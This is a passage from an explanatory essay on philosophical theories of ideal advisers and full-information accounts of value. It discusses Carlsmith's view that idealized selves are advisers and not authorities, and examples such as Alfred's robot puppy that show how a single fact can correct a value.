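Using the process that an ideal Joe would favour is circular, because we have to choose a process for idealizing Joe before we can work out what the ideal Joe would favour. Requiring the ideal Joe to approve of the process that produced him doesn't help either. If somebody brainwashed Joe into caring only about paperclips, the new Joe might well be grateful and believe he had been enlightened.

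One reply is to proceed in small steps. Joe could start with changes he already trusts, such as a good night's sleep, more time to think and better evidence, and let the improved Joe choose the next change. This is sensible advice for someone who is tired or rushed. It gets less reliable as the obvious improvements run out, because each Joe must then choose what sort of person to become, and a different early choice might lead to very different values.

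Joe might also defer to his ideal selves as a kind of bet. Only if he has no firm values yet does he seem to have nothing to lose, since he gains by listening to them if they would all agree and is no worse off if they wouldn't. A man who is already sure that he loves his children has a great deal to lose by deferring to a process that might lead him to stop caring about them.

Carlsmith thinks ideal selves can still be useful despite the disagreements. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. But he concludes that ideal selves are advisers, and that he has to choose how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that ideal self.

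### Correcting one mistake

None of these objections gives Lonnie a reason to drink the milk. His doctor doesn't need to know what every possible life would be like for him. A leaflet about dehydration would change his mind just as well as a film, and he could learn the facts in any order. Enoch's question is also easy to answer here, since Lonnie already wants to feel better and the doctor is only telling him how.

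A single fact can correct a terminal value too, as it did for Walter when he learned how his dog had been poisoned. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing. Alfred cares about the puppy for its own sake, but he would stop if he knew this. We can say that he is making a mistake without knowing what he would think about jazz, God or the future of humanity if he knew everything.

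We have to tell Alfred the truth about the robot and see what he wants, because we can't assume that we know. He might have grown so fond of it that he would keep looking after it anyway, as people keep old teddy bears, but for a different reason than before.

A full-information account requires much more, because it has to specify what people would want after every fact has affected them. A vet could have corrected Clara if she had believed that pigs feel no pain, but no fact from the vet would settle which week she should have had first.
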